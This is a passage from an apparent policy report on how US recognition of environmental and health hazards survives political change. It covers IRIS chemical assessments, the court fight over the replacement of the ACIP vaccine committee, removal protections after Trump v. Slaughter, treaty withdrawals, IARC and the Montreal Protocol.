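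Congress first used the Act in March 2001, against an OSHA rule on repetitive strain and similar workplace injuries. OSHA has not issued a general standard on these injuries since. The Act does not define "substantially the same", and because it restricts judicial review, courts have hardly tested the phrase. A cautious agency may therefore avoid the subject. The Act also makes a rule easier to cancel than to restore, since a simple majority can cancel it but a law to bring it back would normally need 60 senators.

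In May 2025 Congress used the Act to cancel efficiency standards for some gas water heaters and for walk-in coolers. The appliance clause that blocked the Department of Energy in 2004 did not prevent this, because it restrains only the department. A month later Congress cancelled a 2024 EPA rule that had kept large emitters of mercury and six other persistent pollutants under strict standards even after they cut their emissions.

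The Act can also protect a hazard rule. In 2021 Congress used it to disapprove a rule from the first Trump administration that had dropped methane limits for oil and gas operations. The disapproval revived the limits and barred EPA from issuing substantially the same repeal again. The Act applies only to recent rules, so Congress can't use it to remove a list it wrote into a statute years ago, though it can still repeal the list through ordinary legislation.

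### The wording that held

Where protection held, the decisive words limited removal itself, whatever the agency's reasons. For mercury, the phrase "any source category" meant that EPA could not invent another way to take any class of plant off the list. The appliance clause forbade lowering a minimum standard, and the court made the ban effective by applying it from the date the standard was published. For soot, the requirement to protect public health kept cost out of the decision, and EPA's claim that its own rule was unlawful failed because one sentence of the statute lacked the word "thorough". The courts decided each dispute on the text, so a new administration's view of the science was irrelevant.

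The word "revision" in the drinking-water clause is weaker, because it lets EPA argue that a withdrawal is not a revision. A clause that covered any revision, withdrawal or postponement from the day of publication, except by court order, would answer both of EPA's arguments about PFAS. But on its own it would be as rigid as the appliance clause, and more rigid than delisting criteria that set the same standard of evidence for adding and removing a hazard.

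## Independent science bodies: the chemical assessment programme and the vaccine committee

When a statute sets conditions for removing a hazard's official status, someone still has to judge whether the evidence meets them. In the US government, that is often the job of a scientific body described as independent. An administration that breaks up the body or replaces its members may get a different judgement without changing the statute.

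A body can be independent in some respects and not in others. Its legal basis determines who can abolish it. Its independence also depends on who appoints and dismisses the scientists, who pays for their work, and whether they need permission to publish it. A law that obliges someone to act on their advice adds to the body's influence rather than its independence, but it makes the body more worth controlling and, as with the federal carcinogen list, can give outsiders grounds to sue.

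The second Trump administration has remade two independent science bodies. The Integrated Risk Information System (IRIS) was EPA's central programme for assessing the toxicity of chemicals. The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) advises CDC on which vaccines to recommend. When ACIP recommends a vaccine for every child, it also judges that the disease is dangerous enough to justify one, even though it does not list hazards.

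| | IRIS | ACIP |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | EPA created it in 1985, and Congress never authorised it | The Public Health Service created it in 1964, and several statutes now refer to its recommendations |
| Appointment and dismissal | EPA employees, whom the agency can move to other work | Outside experts chosen by the health secretary, with no statutory protection from dismissal |
| Budget | Part of EPA's research budget | CDC supplies the money and staff |
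| Publication | After review inside government, outside peer review and public comment | Open meetings and public votes; the CDC director then adopts the recommendation |
| Duty to act on the advice | None | Private insurers, Medicaid and other federal programmes must cover recommended vaccines |

The two bodies were about equally vulnerable on staffing and funding. They differed mainly in the last row, which largely explains why doctors could sue the government over ACIP, while EPA ended IRIS's central role with a memo.

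### How IRIS worked

EPA set up IRIS as an internal database so that its offices would stop using different toxicity figures for the same chemical. At first, the offices that write regulations drafted the entries, and agency work groups agreed on them. In 1996, EPA moved the drafting to its Office of Research and Development, its main scientific arm, and added outside peer review.

IRIS covered the first two steps of risk assessment, hazard identification and dose-response. For harms other than cancer, its scientists usually looked for a dose that people could take in every day without appreciable risk. If rats showed no harm at 5 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, an assessor might divide by 10 because people may be more sensitive than rats, and by 10 again because some people are more sensitive than others, which gives 0.05 milligrams per kilogram. For many carcinogens, the scientists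 instead estimated how much each unit of exposure adds to a person's lifetime risk of cancer, normally assuming that the risk falls in a straight line to zero as exposure falls.

No law required anyone to use these figures, but EPA's own offices and other health agencies relied on them, so a lower figure could eventually mean a stricter limit on a factory. The White House budget office took over coordinating other agencies' reviews of the drafts in 2004, and EPA took the job back in 2009 under a new 13-step process. IRIS's control over publication was therefore weak well before 2025.

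In January 2025 more than 80 industry groups urged EPA to stop using IRIS assessments in its rules. That July the agency announced that it would close its research office. IRIS stayed in that office until February 2026, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *EPA Directed a Shift Away from Using IRIS Values* (2026). In a memo on 27 April, Fotouhi returned the work to the regulatory offices, roughly the arrangement that existed before 1996. He also told those offices to review past decisions that had used IRIS values, and encouraged states and other outside users to do the same.

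The old assessments remain online, so EPA has not deleted its recognition of any chemical hazard, but it has stopped maintaining the assessments centrally and has encouraged people to doubt them. Existing limits do not change automatically, because EPA would need a new rulemaking to weaken each one. But an assessment that nobody updates will become easier to dismiss as out of date.

### EPA's case for dispersing the work

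One of Fotouhi's two main arguments is that IRIS scientists made a cautious assumption at each step, and that the effects of these assumptions multiply. If an assessor makes four choices and each makes the estimate of danger three times too high, the final estimate is 81 times too high, even though each choice looks reasonable.

The other is that a single figure fits EPA's various statutes badly. The laws on pesticides, drinking water and industrial chemicals require EPA to answer different questions, and an assessor's choices about whom to protect, or what counts as harm, may depend on which law applies. The pesticide office already does its own complete assessments, using data that its rules require. Fotouhi adds that reconciling IRIS values with the statutes has sometimes delayed new protections.

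The argument about statutes is reasonable for some choices but much weaker for others. A workplace law may need to focus on adult workers, while a drinking water law has to consider infants. But whether a chemical causes leukaemia doesn't depend on the statute. Fotouhi's list of judgements to move to the regulatory offices includes the shape of the dose-response curve, which is largely a question of biology.

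Critics also worry about who will make these judgements. An office writing a rule deals directly with the companies that will pay for it and with political appointees who may want it weakened. If that office also chooses the toxicity figure, it can turn an objection to the cost into a finding that the chemical is less dangerous. The National Academy of Sciences committee wanted agencies to keep risk assessment distinct from risk management largely for this reason, but it did not recommend putting them in separate organisations. The critics' case for a central office therefore depends less on principle than on whether the regulatory offices will keep outside peer review and publish their reasoning. Fotouhi lets each office decide how to make its assessments available.

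### Ethylene oxide

Ethylene oxide gas sterilises about half of the medical devices used in the United States. In 2016 IRIS concluded, based largely on a study of about 18,000 workers at sterilising plants, that inhaling the gas causes cancer. It estimated that the gas was roughly 30 times as potent as EPA had previously thought. Texas regulators estimated a far lower potency. Industry challenged EPA's use of the IRIS value in a rule on chemical plants, but the D.C. Circuit upheld that use in 2024.

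Fotouhi cites the criticism that the value was at least 10,000 times lower than the levels that occur naturally in the human body. The value is a concentration linked to one extra cancer per million people, not a boundary between safe and poisonous air, so the comparison doesn't show that the assessment is absurd. On a straight-line model, 10,000 times that exposure would cause cancer in about one person in a hundred. The cancers in question, breast and lymphoid cancers, are considerably more common than that, so the body's own ethylene oxide could in principle cause some of them.

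The comparison does show that nobody could detect an effect as small as one in a million against the natural background. EPA is right to warn regulators against misusing the IRIS value as a safety threshold, but the warning is no reason to think that additional exposure is harmless.

EPA's own correction is much smaller. In March 2026, when it proposed to reconsider its limits on sterilising plants, it said the value was up to five times too low. It attributed this to the choice of statistical model and the use of an upper confidence limit, a deliberately high estimate that the true risk probably does not exceed. Fotouhi's memo repeats the calculation but omits "up to" and describes the gas as five times safer.

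Even after a fivefold correction, the value would be at least 2,000 times below natural levels, so the two cautious choices that EPA identified explain very little of the gap. Using an upper limit also reflects a preference for false alarms over missed dangers, as in the saccharin listing. The evidence from the workers would stay the same if a government changed that preference.

### Formaldehyde

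Both sides can find support for their view of IRIS in its assessment of formaldehyde, a chemical used in wood glues and embalming fluid. A 2010 draft linked formaldehyde to leukaemia as well as cancers of the nose and throat. In 2011 a National Academies committee found that EPA had not adequately supported the leukaemia conclusion. Work stopped during the first Trump administration, and EPA did not release a new draft until 2022. A second National Academies committee broadly endorsed that draft, and EPA kept the link to leukaemia in the final assessment, which it completed in August 2024.

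Revising the assessment took fourteen years. Some of the delay was useful, because the scientists fixed real faults that the first peer review had found. Politics also caused delay, and the research office had no power to publish over the objections of EPA's leaders.

In December 2025 EPA's chemicals office proposed to set aside the IRIS cancer estimate and treat formaldehyde as having a threshold, so that air clean enough to prevent eye and nose irritation would also be clean enough to prevent cancer. There is a serious scientific argument for a threshold in nasal cancer, because rats develop nasal tumours mainly at doses that damage the tissue, and the body produces formaldehyde naturally. It is less clear that the argument works for leukaemia.

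The two positions were only sixteen months apart. The change of government, and of the office making the judgement, probably explains the difference better than any new evidence does. EPA still has to defend the new approach in a formal process, and anyone who wants to challenge that approach can use the older assessment.

### The replacement of the vaccine committee

ACIP had a stronger legal position because Congress had written it into other laws. Private insurers must cover ACIP-recommended vaccines at no cost to the patient. Medicaid and veterans' benefits also depend on the committee's recommendations, as does a programme that buys vaccines for children who might otherwise go without.

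On 9 June 2025 Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. dismissed all 17 members of the vaccine committee. He said that the committee had persistent conflicts of interest and had become little more than a rubber stamp for new vaccines. The health department added that without the dismissals, the administration could not have appointed a majority until 2028. This version of the democratic argument for easy removal has some force, since staggered terms would have left the previous government's appointees in control for most of a presidential term, but it does not justify choosing replacements who know less about vaccines.

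The first new members arrived two days later. Over the next six months the committee voted against flu vaccines containing the preservative thimerosal, ended the routine recommendation of Covid vaccines, and dropped the general recommendation that newborns receive a hepatitis B vaccine. Eight of the new members voted for the last change and three voted against it.

The largest change bypassed the committee. On 5 January 2026 CDC's acting director, Jim O'Neill, reduced the number of diseases for which the agency recommended routine childhood vaccination from 17 to 11. He moved several vaccines, including those against influenza, rotavirus and hepatitis A, to narrower categories, either for high-risk children or for "shared clinical decision-making", in which the doctor and parents decide case by case with no default in favour of vaccinating. O'Neill acted on the advice of the heads of three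 other health agencies, after a presidential instruction to bring the schedule closer to those of other developed countries.

The administration argued that a shorter list would increase public trust and therefore the use of the most important vaccines, such as the one against measles. Denmark and some other rich countries do recommend fewer vaccines than the United States, so it would have been reasonable to ask a committee of experts about this, but CDC did not.

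### The ruling of March 2026

The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups had sued in July 2025 and later widened the case. On 16 March 2026 a federal judge in Boston ruled largely in their favour. The judge found that they would probably win, and suspended the January schedule, the appointments of 13 members and all the new committee's votes while the case continued (Murphy, 2026, *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction*).

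The government had argued that vaccine recommendations are only advice, which courts cannot review. EPA had won with similar arguments about its report on secondhand smoke and its advisory on a chemical in drinking water. Judge Murphy rejected the argument because the vaccine schedule affects what insurers must pay for and whether doctors are protected from lawsuits. When Murphy asked whether a court could review a CDC policy of encouraging people to catch measles, the government's lawyer said it could not.

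Murphy held that CDC must at least consider ACIP's recommendations before changing the schedule, because the statutes that refer to the committee would otherwise make little sense. He did not decide whether the director may reject the committee's advice after considering it. Apart from those statutes, CDC had abandoned a decades-old practice and given no reason except the president's instruction.

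In May 2025 Kennedy told CDC to stop recommending Covid vaccines for pregnant women and healthy children. This was the one change Murphy did not suspend, because it was either a preliminary step that courts cannot review or one that CDC's later changes had superseded. A department that acts in stages can make it hard to identify which decision a court should review.

### What counts as a balanced committee

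The appointments fell under the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972, which had also applied to the Department of Energy's Climate Working Group. The Act requires a committee's membership to be "fairly balanced" in points of view and in relation to the committee's functions. It also requires agencies to prevent the official who appoints the members from improperly influencing their advice. The Act does not cover groups made up entirely of federal employees, so it could not have protected the scientists at IRIS.

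To assess whether ACIP was balanced, Murphy asked whether its members were equipped for its function, which is to advise on the use of vaccines. Balance does not mean equal numbers on each side of a dispute. Of the 15 members at the time, at most six seemed to have meaningful experience with vaccines. Others were accomplished in different fields, including psychiatry, heart disease and emergency medicine. Murphy reasoned that people outside the relevant expert community cannot represent the range of opinion within it.

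The way Kennedy chose the new members counted as further evidence. The Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Court Order Presses Pause on New ACIP Committee* (2026) explains that appointments had traditionally taken about two years and involved letters of recommendation and a detailed review by a steering committee. The search for the first replacements may have begun before the dismissals, but Kennedy had been in office for less than four months.

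This protection is weaker than it looks. Murphy judged the committee against its charter and membership balance plan, both of which the health department wrote and could rewrite. Since December 2025, the federal regulation has no longer required agencies to have such a plan. A future secretary who took more time, wrote a looser charter and appointed a few dissenting vaccine researchers might well satisfy the Act. The Act also gives members no right to keep their seats, and the court did not reinstate the 17 members Kennedy had dismissed.

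### A committee that could not meet

After the ruling, ACIP still existed and its earlier recommendations were mostly back in force, but it had only two remaining appointees, whom Kennedy had named in late February. Murphy had refused to select acceptable members or to forbid the committee to meet, and left the department to assemble a lawful committee. The department did not, and at the appeal hearing its lawyer said the court might block any new appointments too.

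The government appealed only the suspension of the 13 members, not the rulings on the schedule and the votes, perhaps because a committee it chose could later adopt the same changes through the proper procedure. In the government's *Motion to Expedite Appeal and for Expedited Briefing Schedule*, Woodward and Zorn (2026) complained that one judge had "frozen the architecture" of the national immunization system.

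The First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston, heard the case on 6 October 2026. Raymond (2026), in *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments*, reports that some of the judges had doubts about the order. Chief Judge David Barron said it did not explain why the law authorised or justified blocking the appointees, and found it hard to tell what harm the block was meant to prevent. Murphy had described the harm as an unbalanced committee continuing to vote, but had also called irreparable harm a close question. The docket in Georgetown Law's *American Academy of Pediatrics et al v Kennedy et al* listed no decision as of 23 October.

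By the time of the hearing, ACIP had cancelled two meetings and was likely to cancel a third. The old recommendations remained in place because nobody could vote to remove them, but nobody could vote to update them either. If regulators approve a new vaccine while the committee is unable to vote, insurers have no duty under these laws to cover it.

President Trump tried to get around the deadlock with two executive orders. The first, on 29 May, called for closer alignment with other countries, but its immediate effect was rhetorical because the committee was blocked, according to a specialist quoted in CIDRAP's *Trump executive order directs CDC to ‘realign’ childhood vaccine recommendations*. The second, the White House's *Delivering Gold Standard Childhood Vaccine Recommendations for Americans* (2026), followed on 10 August and blamed the litigation for the delay. It brought back the 11-disease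 schedule without ACIP, as AJMC's *Trump Childhood Vaccine Order* (2026) describes. It also gave a role to the Task Force on Safer Childhood Vaccines, which Kennedy had recently revived, according to the Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *New Executive Order Undermines Child Health* (2026).

Groom Law Group's *White House Issues Executive Order on Childhood Vaccine Recommendations* points out that the August order did not immediately change what insurers must cover. The order gave the health department 90 days to develop proposals. The president can change what the government tells parents, but the coverage laws refer to ACIP, and only Congress can rewrite those laws. Parents may still be confused, especially since medical societies now publish their own schedules.

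### Whether Congress can protect members from dismissal

A law allowing the government to dismiss a body's members only for misconduct or neglect would be an obvious remedy, but such a law did not stop Trump from dismissing the two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission in March 2025. Congress used that design for many regulatory commissions, including the FTC, which first required health warnings on cigarettes. The FTC's five commissioners served seven-year terms, and the president could remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Trump told the two Democrats that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

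On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president has the power to dismiss the commissioners. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must be able to dismiss the officials who exercise it if he is to answer to voters for what they do. The Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 precedent that had protected the commissioners. Justice Sotomayor objected in dissent that the majority was upsetting more than a century of law and practice.

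The ruling directly concerns one commission, but members of dozens of others have similar protections against removal. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the president can now probably remove those members without cause if their commission makes binding rules, decides cases or sues on the government's behalf. That would include the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which can ban dangerous products. On the same day, the Court upheld the protection of the Federal Reserve's governors because of the Federal Reserve's distinct history, and few scientific bodies could claim a comparable one.

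Members of a body that only gives advice may be easier to protect from dismissal. The Court left open whether Congress can protect officials who exercise no executive power, and a panel that publishes a list of hazards with no legal consequences would have a good case that it exercises none. ACIP's case is weaker because its recommendations create duties for insurers. In *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management* (2025), the Court held that the health secretary could dismiss members of the US Preventive Services Task Force at will. Insurers must follow that panel's recommendations too, and Congress had called it independent but had not expressly restricted dismissals.

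Congress therefore seems to face a trade-off, because the more legal force it gives to scientists' advice, the harder it may be to protect the scientists from dismissal. Legal force also allowed the doctors to sue over ACIP, while users of IRIS had little to challenge because it lacked that force. Congress might soften the trade-off by attaching duties to a published list while leaving the final decision to an official whom the president can dismiss. Courts have yet to test how much protection the panel could then have.

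Congress can still regulate how a body makes decisions. The Congressional Research Service suggests Senate confirmation, minimum attendance for a valid meeting, and supermajority votes. To protect a hazard list, the number of votes required would have to be based on all the commission's seats, including vacant ones. If a five-seat commission needed four votes to remove a hazard, a president could dismiss the two opposition members, but the remaining three could not remove anything. If the same rule applied to additions, they could not list a new hazard either.

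## International commitments and what survives when a country leaves

International recognition of a hazard seems safer from a US president than domestic recognition, because a president can dismiss the members of an American vaccine committee but not the scientists convened by IARC, the World Health Organization's cancer agency. A president can still take the country out of most treaties and organisations, usually on a year's notice. What remains afterwards depends on what the commitment did. It may have bound the state to act, kept a hazard on a list that no single government controls, or prompted a domestic law that stays in force even if the country leaves.

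Since January 2025 the United States has given notice of three major withdrawals.

| | Paris Agreement | UN climate convention | World Health Organization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice given | 27 January 2025 | 27 February 2026 | 22 January 2025 |
| Exit takes effect | 27 January 2026 | 27 February 2027 | 22 January 2026 according to the US; the WHO has not accepted it |
| Conditions for leaving | Three years as a party, then one year's notice | The same | One year's notice and payment of dues |
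| Way back | 30 days after filing the papers, but only for parties to the convention | 90 days after filing the papers | Possibly just paying some of the arrears |

### The climate treaties

Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country writes its own plan for limiting emissions. The United States first left in November 2020, and President Biden filed the papers to rejoin on taking office, so the country was out for about three and a half months. President Trump gave notice again a week after returning to the White House. Under the exit rule, quoted in the United Nations' *C.N.71.2025.TREATIES-XXVII.7.d (Depositary Notification)* (2025), a country must wait three years after joining to give notice, and its exit takes effect a year later. This guarantees about four years of membership, the length of a presidential term. If a president rejoined in 2029, the country could not leave again before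 2033. But the waiting period would mainly restrict that president, because a successor who took office in January 2033 could give notice at once.

The UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, the 1992 treaty on which the Paris Agreement rests, has the same exit rule. On 7 January 2026 Trump ordered withdrawal from it and 65 other international bodies because, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026), they no longer serve American interests. The order, printed in the Federal Register as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), defined withdrawal from UN bodies as ceasing to take part in them or fund them, so for some weeks it was unclear whether the country would formally leave the treaty. The United Nations' *C.N.102.2026.TREATIES-XXVII.7 (Depositary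 Notification)* (2026) confirmed that the United States had given formal notice. It is the first country to do so, and it remains a party until late February 2027.

These treaties never placed strict obligations on the US. Sue Biniaz, a former US climate negotiator, and the law professor Jean Galbraith point out in Just Security's *Legal and Practical Implications of the U.S. Withdrawal* that the convention's emissions target was not legally binding, because the US had insisted on that. The convention did require regular reports on national emissions, but the US failed to submit one in 2025, while it was still a member. They expect US behaviour outside the convention to be hard to distinguish from its behaviour in 2025.

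The treaties also did not lead Congress to cap carbon dioxide emissions, so there was no such law to remain in force after the exit. The exit may even weaken state laws. According to Clark's *DOJ: Treaty withdrawal bolsters case against NY climate law* (2026), the Justice Department is suing New York and Vermont over laws that charge energy producers for past emissions, and argues that leaving the convention strengthens its claim that such laws interfere with foreign policy. New York argues that the exit weakens that claim, since the government no longer has a treaty policy for the law to conflict with.

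### Whether a president needs the Senate

The US Senate approved the climate convention in 1992 without opposition. The Constitution requires two-thirds of the senators voting to approve such a treaty before the country joins, but it has no rule for leaving one. The mainstream view among lawyers is that a president may leave alone if the treaty allows it and neither the Senate nor Congress has set limits. Harold Koh, a former legal adviser to the State Department, argues instead for a "mirror image rule", under which leaving would need the approval of Congress or of two-thirds of the Senate. *Can a President Unilaterally Withdraw—and Rejoin—the UN Climate Treaty?* (Nevitt and Patel, 2026) calls this theory compelling but untested.

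US courts have avoided deciding whether a president can leave a treaty without Congress. In 1979 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to President Carter's ending of a defence treaty with Taiwan, without a majority opinion on whether he had the power to end it. In 2002 a trial judge ruled that the end of a missile treaty with Russia was a political question that courts cannot resolve. Congress has barred presidents from leaving NATO on their own, but it has passed no similar law for the climate convention. Such a law might not settle the question. When Congress set a waiting period for leaving the Open Skies Treaty, which covers military observation flights, Justice Department lawyers in Trump's first term concluded that the requirement interfered with the president's exclusive powers.

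Experts also disagree about whether the US could rejoin the UNFCCC without another Senate vote. Biniaz and Galbraith think a future president could do so because the Senate's 1992 consent is still in effect. In Carbon Brief's *What Trump’s US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean* (2026), the Yale law professor Oona Hathaway supports this view by pointing out that presidents withdrew the US from the International Labour Organization (ILO) and UNESCO and later rejoined both, in the ILO's case without asking Congress. Joanna Depledge, who studies climate negotiations at Cambridge, thinks the US now has no way to rejoin because it would need Senate approval.

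Hathaway's side seems to have the better argument, since the 1992 resolution contains no time limit and courts would probably be as reluctant to block a return as they have been to block an exit. But the Senate could repeal the resolution, and no court has ruled on the theory. If the theory is right, treaty membership is not very durable but is easy to restore. A new president could return the United States to both treaties about four months after filing the papers.

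### Duties that do not depend on membership

Leaving a treaty ends only the duties that come from the treaty. The state must still obey customary international law, which consists of rules that states generally follow and accept as law. In July 2025 the International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, applied these rules to climate change in a unanimous advisory opinion requested by the General Assembly. It held that every state, whether or not it belongs to the climate treaties, must use due diligence to prevent significant harm to the climate and must cooperate with other states.

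The court treated fully carrying out the climate treaties as evidence that a state has largely met its customary duties. A state outside the treaties may also meet those duties if it cooperates with the members in an equivalent way. If it doesn't, it bears the full burden of showing that its policies comply with those duties. On this reasoning, the United States will have more to prove after February 2027.

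The judges added that a state in breach may have to stop the conduct and pay compensation, if the injured state shows a sufficiently direct and certain link between the conduct and the harm. They also accepted the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, as the best available science. But an advisory opinion is not binding, and the United States withdrew its general acceptance of the court's jurisdiction in the 1980s, so another country would struggle to sue it there. The opinion's main use is as an authority for lawyers to cite in other courts.

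### An organisation with no exit clause

The WHO's founders left withdrawal out of its constitution because they wanted every country to take part in fighting disease. When the United States joined in 1948, Congress reserved the right to leave on one year's notice, provided that the country met its financial obligations for the organisation's current fiscal year in full. A US government print of the *WHO constitution* (1946) quotes the joint resolution that set these terms.

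HHS's *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026) attributes the US withdrawal to the WHO's handling of the Covid pandemic, its failure to reform and the political influence of its member states. The US government considers that it left on 22 January 2026, but it had not paid its dues for 2024 and 2025. *Stars and Stripes No Longer Flying at WHO* (Fletcher, 2026) puts these at $260.6 million. Half of that dates from Biden's last year in office. According to CIDRAP's *US formally withdraws from World Health Organization, leaving debt*, the State Department told NPR that the US would pay nothing before leaving.

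The WHO's director-general argued that members need not accept the exit until the US had paid. In May 2026 a committee of the World Health Assembly, where the members meet, agreed to suspend American voting rights from May 2027 if the dues remained unpaid. This suggests that the US is still a member, and Gian Luca Burci, once the WHO's chief lawyer, said in Health Policy Watch's *World Health Assembly to Suspend USA’s Voting Rights, Retains Iran’s* that the WHO regards it as one. The United Nations' notice of the withdrawal, *C.N.68.2025.TREATIES-IX.1 (Depositary Notification)* (2025), is also cautious, stating that it "would take effect", whereas the notices about the climate treaties state that withdrawal "shall take effect".

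The lack of an exit clause did not keep American money or staff in the WHO, which cut its budget by 21 percent and laid off nearly a quarter of its workforce. It may matter more if the United States wants to return. When the Soviet Union and six allied governments announced in 1949 and 1950 that they were leaving, the WHO called them inactive members. They resumed their places a few years later by paying a fraction of what they owed. A future American president might be able to do the same without asking Congress to approve rejoining, though Congress would probably have to appropriate the money.

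Some of the WHO's rules also bind countries that do nothing. Amendments to the International Health Regulations, which cover the international response to outbreaks, were due to bind the US unless it rejected them by 19 July 2025, and HHS's *The United States Rejects Amendments to International Health Regulations* (2025) warned that leaving the WHO would not prevent this. The health secretary and the secretary of state rejected them on 18 July, arguing that they would let the WHO order lockdowns, although the WHO's recommendations under the regulations are not binding. A default of this kind protects a commitment from neglect but does little to stop a government from deliberately rejecting it.

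### Assessments and lists that continue

A scientific body can continue its work after a government stops taking part. According to Carbon Brief, the IPCC has no formal exit procedure. The US government has missed the panel's meetings since early 2025 and nominated no authors for the next reports, but other organisations put American scientists forward, and 55 of the authors work at US institutions. The government has given up its say in the wording of the reports. The larger threat is probably to the panel's budget, since the US has supplied around 30 percent of all voluntary contributions since the panel began.

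IARC's list of carcinogens is more independent of national governments. Member governments set the agency's budget but don't vote on classifications. For each review, IARC invites a working group of independent scientists to assess studies of people, animal experiments and research on how the agent might cause cancer. The group grades each type of evidence separately, then combines the grades into a classification.

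| Group | Meaning | Usual basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carcinogenic to humans | Sufficient evidence in people |
| 2A | Probably carcinogenic | Two of: limited evidence in people, sufficient evidence in animals, strong evidence of mechanism |
| 2B | Possibly carcinogenic | One of those three |
| 3 | Not classifiable | Evidence too weak, or a mechanism that does not operate in people |

The list is fairly flexible, as the saccharin case showed. Coffee moved from 2B to 3 in 2016, after larger studies failed to confirm an earlier link with bladder cancer. DEHP, a chemical used to soften plastics, moved from 2B to 3 in 2000 because scientists thought the mechanism behind rodent tumours did not apply to people. In 2011 another working group was no longer convinced and moved it back to 2B. A mistaken removal is less likely to be permanent if it can be reversed when the evidence changes.

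American pressure on IARC increased after March 2015, when it classified the weedkiller glyphosate as probably carcinogenic, contradicting EPA and the European Food Safety Authority. The disagreement comes partly from the difference between hazard and risk, and partly from how the agencies weighed the animal and human studies. In 2018 a House committee moved to withhold the US contribution of about $2 million a year, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *Congressional committee cuts funding to IARC* (2018). A news report reposted as Genetic Literacy Project's *U.S. defunding International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC)* (2026) says the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, is now cutting its ties with IARC.

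The government has treated IARC less consistently than this suggests. IARC was not among the 66 bodies in Trump's January order. At the agency's council on 27 May 2026, an American delegate urged the other members not to delay reforming how they share costs, according to IARC's *Minutes of the Second Meeting* (2026). Twelve days later, the health and state departments called IARC's work "politicized" in HHS's *Joint Statement on the Preeminence of the U.S. Government Regulating Health Risks* (2026), Columbia Gorge News reports. Companies facing lawsuits over weedkiller or baby powder may find that statement useful, because plaintiffs' lawyers rely heavily on IARC's findings.

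None of this pressure has changed glyphosate's classification. A large country also has less financial leverage over IARC than over the WHO, because IARC's members split 70 percent of its budget equally and only the rest according to their economic capacity. Unpaid contributions rose from €6.5 million to €10.2 million during 2025, but IARC's *Annual Financial Report 2025* does not attribute the increase to the United States. Iran alone owes €5.4 million, according to IARC's *Notification of Withdrawal of a Participating State* (2026).

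Losing research ties could do more damage in the long run. IARC's working groups review published studies, and American institutes pay for many of the large ones. A government can therefore reduce the evidence available for future entries even if it cannot edit IARC's list.

### Why the ozone treaty has lasted

Countries adopted the Montreal Protocol in 1987 to limit chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), refrigerants and propellants that destroy the ozone layer. Every UN member state has joined and none has left. Trump's January order did not mention the protocol. The exit clause doesn't explain why countries have stayed, because it lets them leave on one year's notice once they have been bound for a few years, much as the Paris Agreement does.

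Under the Montreal Protocol, expert panels report at least every four years on the science, the environmental effects and the available technology. If the panels find that the cuts are too slow, the parties can adjust the schedule for any chemical already covered. They try for consensus and can otherwise decide by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both developed and developing countries. An adjustment binds every party after about six months, with no new ratification. Adjustments turned the original plan to halve CFC use into a complete phase-out in rich countries by 1996. The treaty also restricts trade in the controlled chemicals with countries outside it, so a country that left would lose legal suppliers and customers.

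The trade measures are a better explanation for why governments stay than the panels or the adjustment procedure. They give every government a reason to join and to stay, and they have become more powerful as the membership has grown. The panels are unlikely to be the main reason, since the climate treaties have a similar body in the IPCC and the United States is leaving anyway. The adjustment procedure explains how the rules became stricter, but stricter rules might equally have driven out a government that disliked them.

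The Montreal Protocol has probably lasted mainly because cheap substitutes meant that governments gave up little by complying. The same panels and trade rules applied to methyl bromide, a soil fumigant, but countries relaxed the limits where compliance was expensive. Strawberry growers had no equally good replacement, and the United States obtained exemptions for them for more than a decade after the 2005 deadline. But the treaty also helped to create the substitutes for CFCs. DuPont, the largest CFC maker, had cut back its search for alternatives around 1980, when CFCs were cheap and new limits seemed unlikely. The prospect of binding limits gave DuPont and its competitors reason to expect a market for substitutes and invest in them.

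Domestic law adds protection in the United States. The Clean Air Act's part on ozone requires EPA to speed up its phase-out schedule if the parties to the Montreal Protocol speed up theirs. Without such a statute, the parties' later decisions may have little legal force in American courts. In 2006 the D.C. Circuit held that it could not enforce their decisions on methyl bromide exemptions as federal law.

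In 2016, the parties extended the treaty to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) through the Kigali Amendment. These gases had replaced CFCs and do not destroy ozone, but they warm the planet. Congress passed the American Innovation and Manufacturing Act in December 2020, during Trump's first term and almost two years before the United States ratified the amendment. The law cuts production and consumption of HFCs in steps, to 15 percent of the baseline by 2036. Chemical and equipment makers supported it, having already invested in the next generation of refrigerants.

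EPA still has some discretion under the Act, and in 2025 it proposed to relax deadlines for some uses, such as supermarket refrigeration. But Congress wrote the overall schedule into the statute, so leaving the Kigali Amendment would not change it. The repeal of the endangerment finding did not remove these limits either, because Congress listed the gases by name without requiring EPA to find them dangerous first.

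## Recognition kept by states, professional bodies and archives

When a federal agency stops recognising a hazard, American states, medical societies and volunteers may still keep records of it. How much these records help depends partly on where their content comes from. Some state laws refer to whatever a federal body currently advises, so they change when the federal advice does. A copy of the earlier advice stays the same but gradually goes out of date. A state can also assess the evidence itself, but that takes scientists and money.

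### State laws that follow the federal vaccine committee

ASTHO's *Impact of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices Recommendations on State Law* (2025), a review by the association of state and territorial health officials, counted nearly 600 statutes and regulations that refer to ACIP, the federal vaccine committee. They cover 49 states, three territories and Washington, D.C. Among other things, they determine which vaccines children need for school, which ones insurers must pay for and which ones pharmacists may give.

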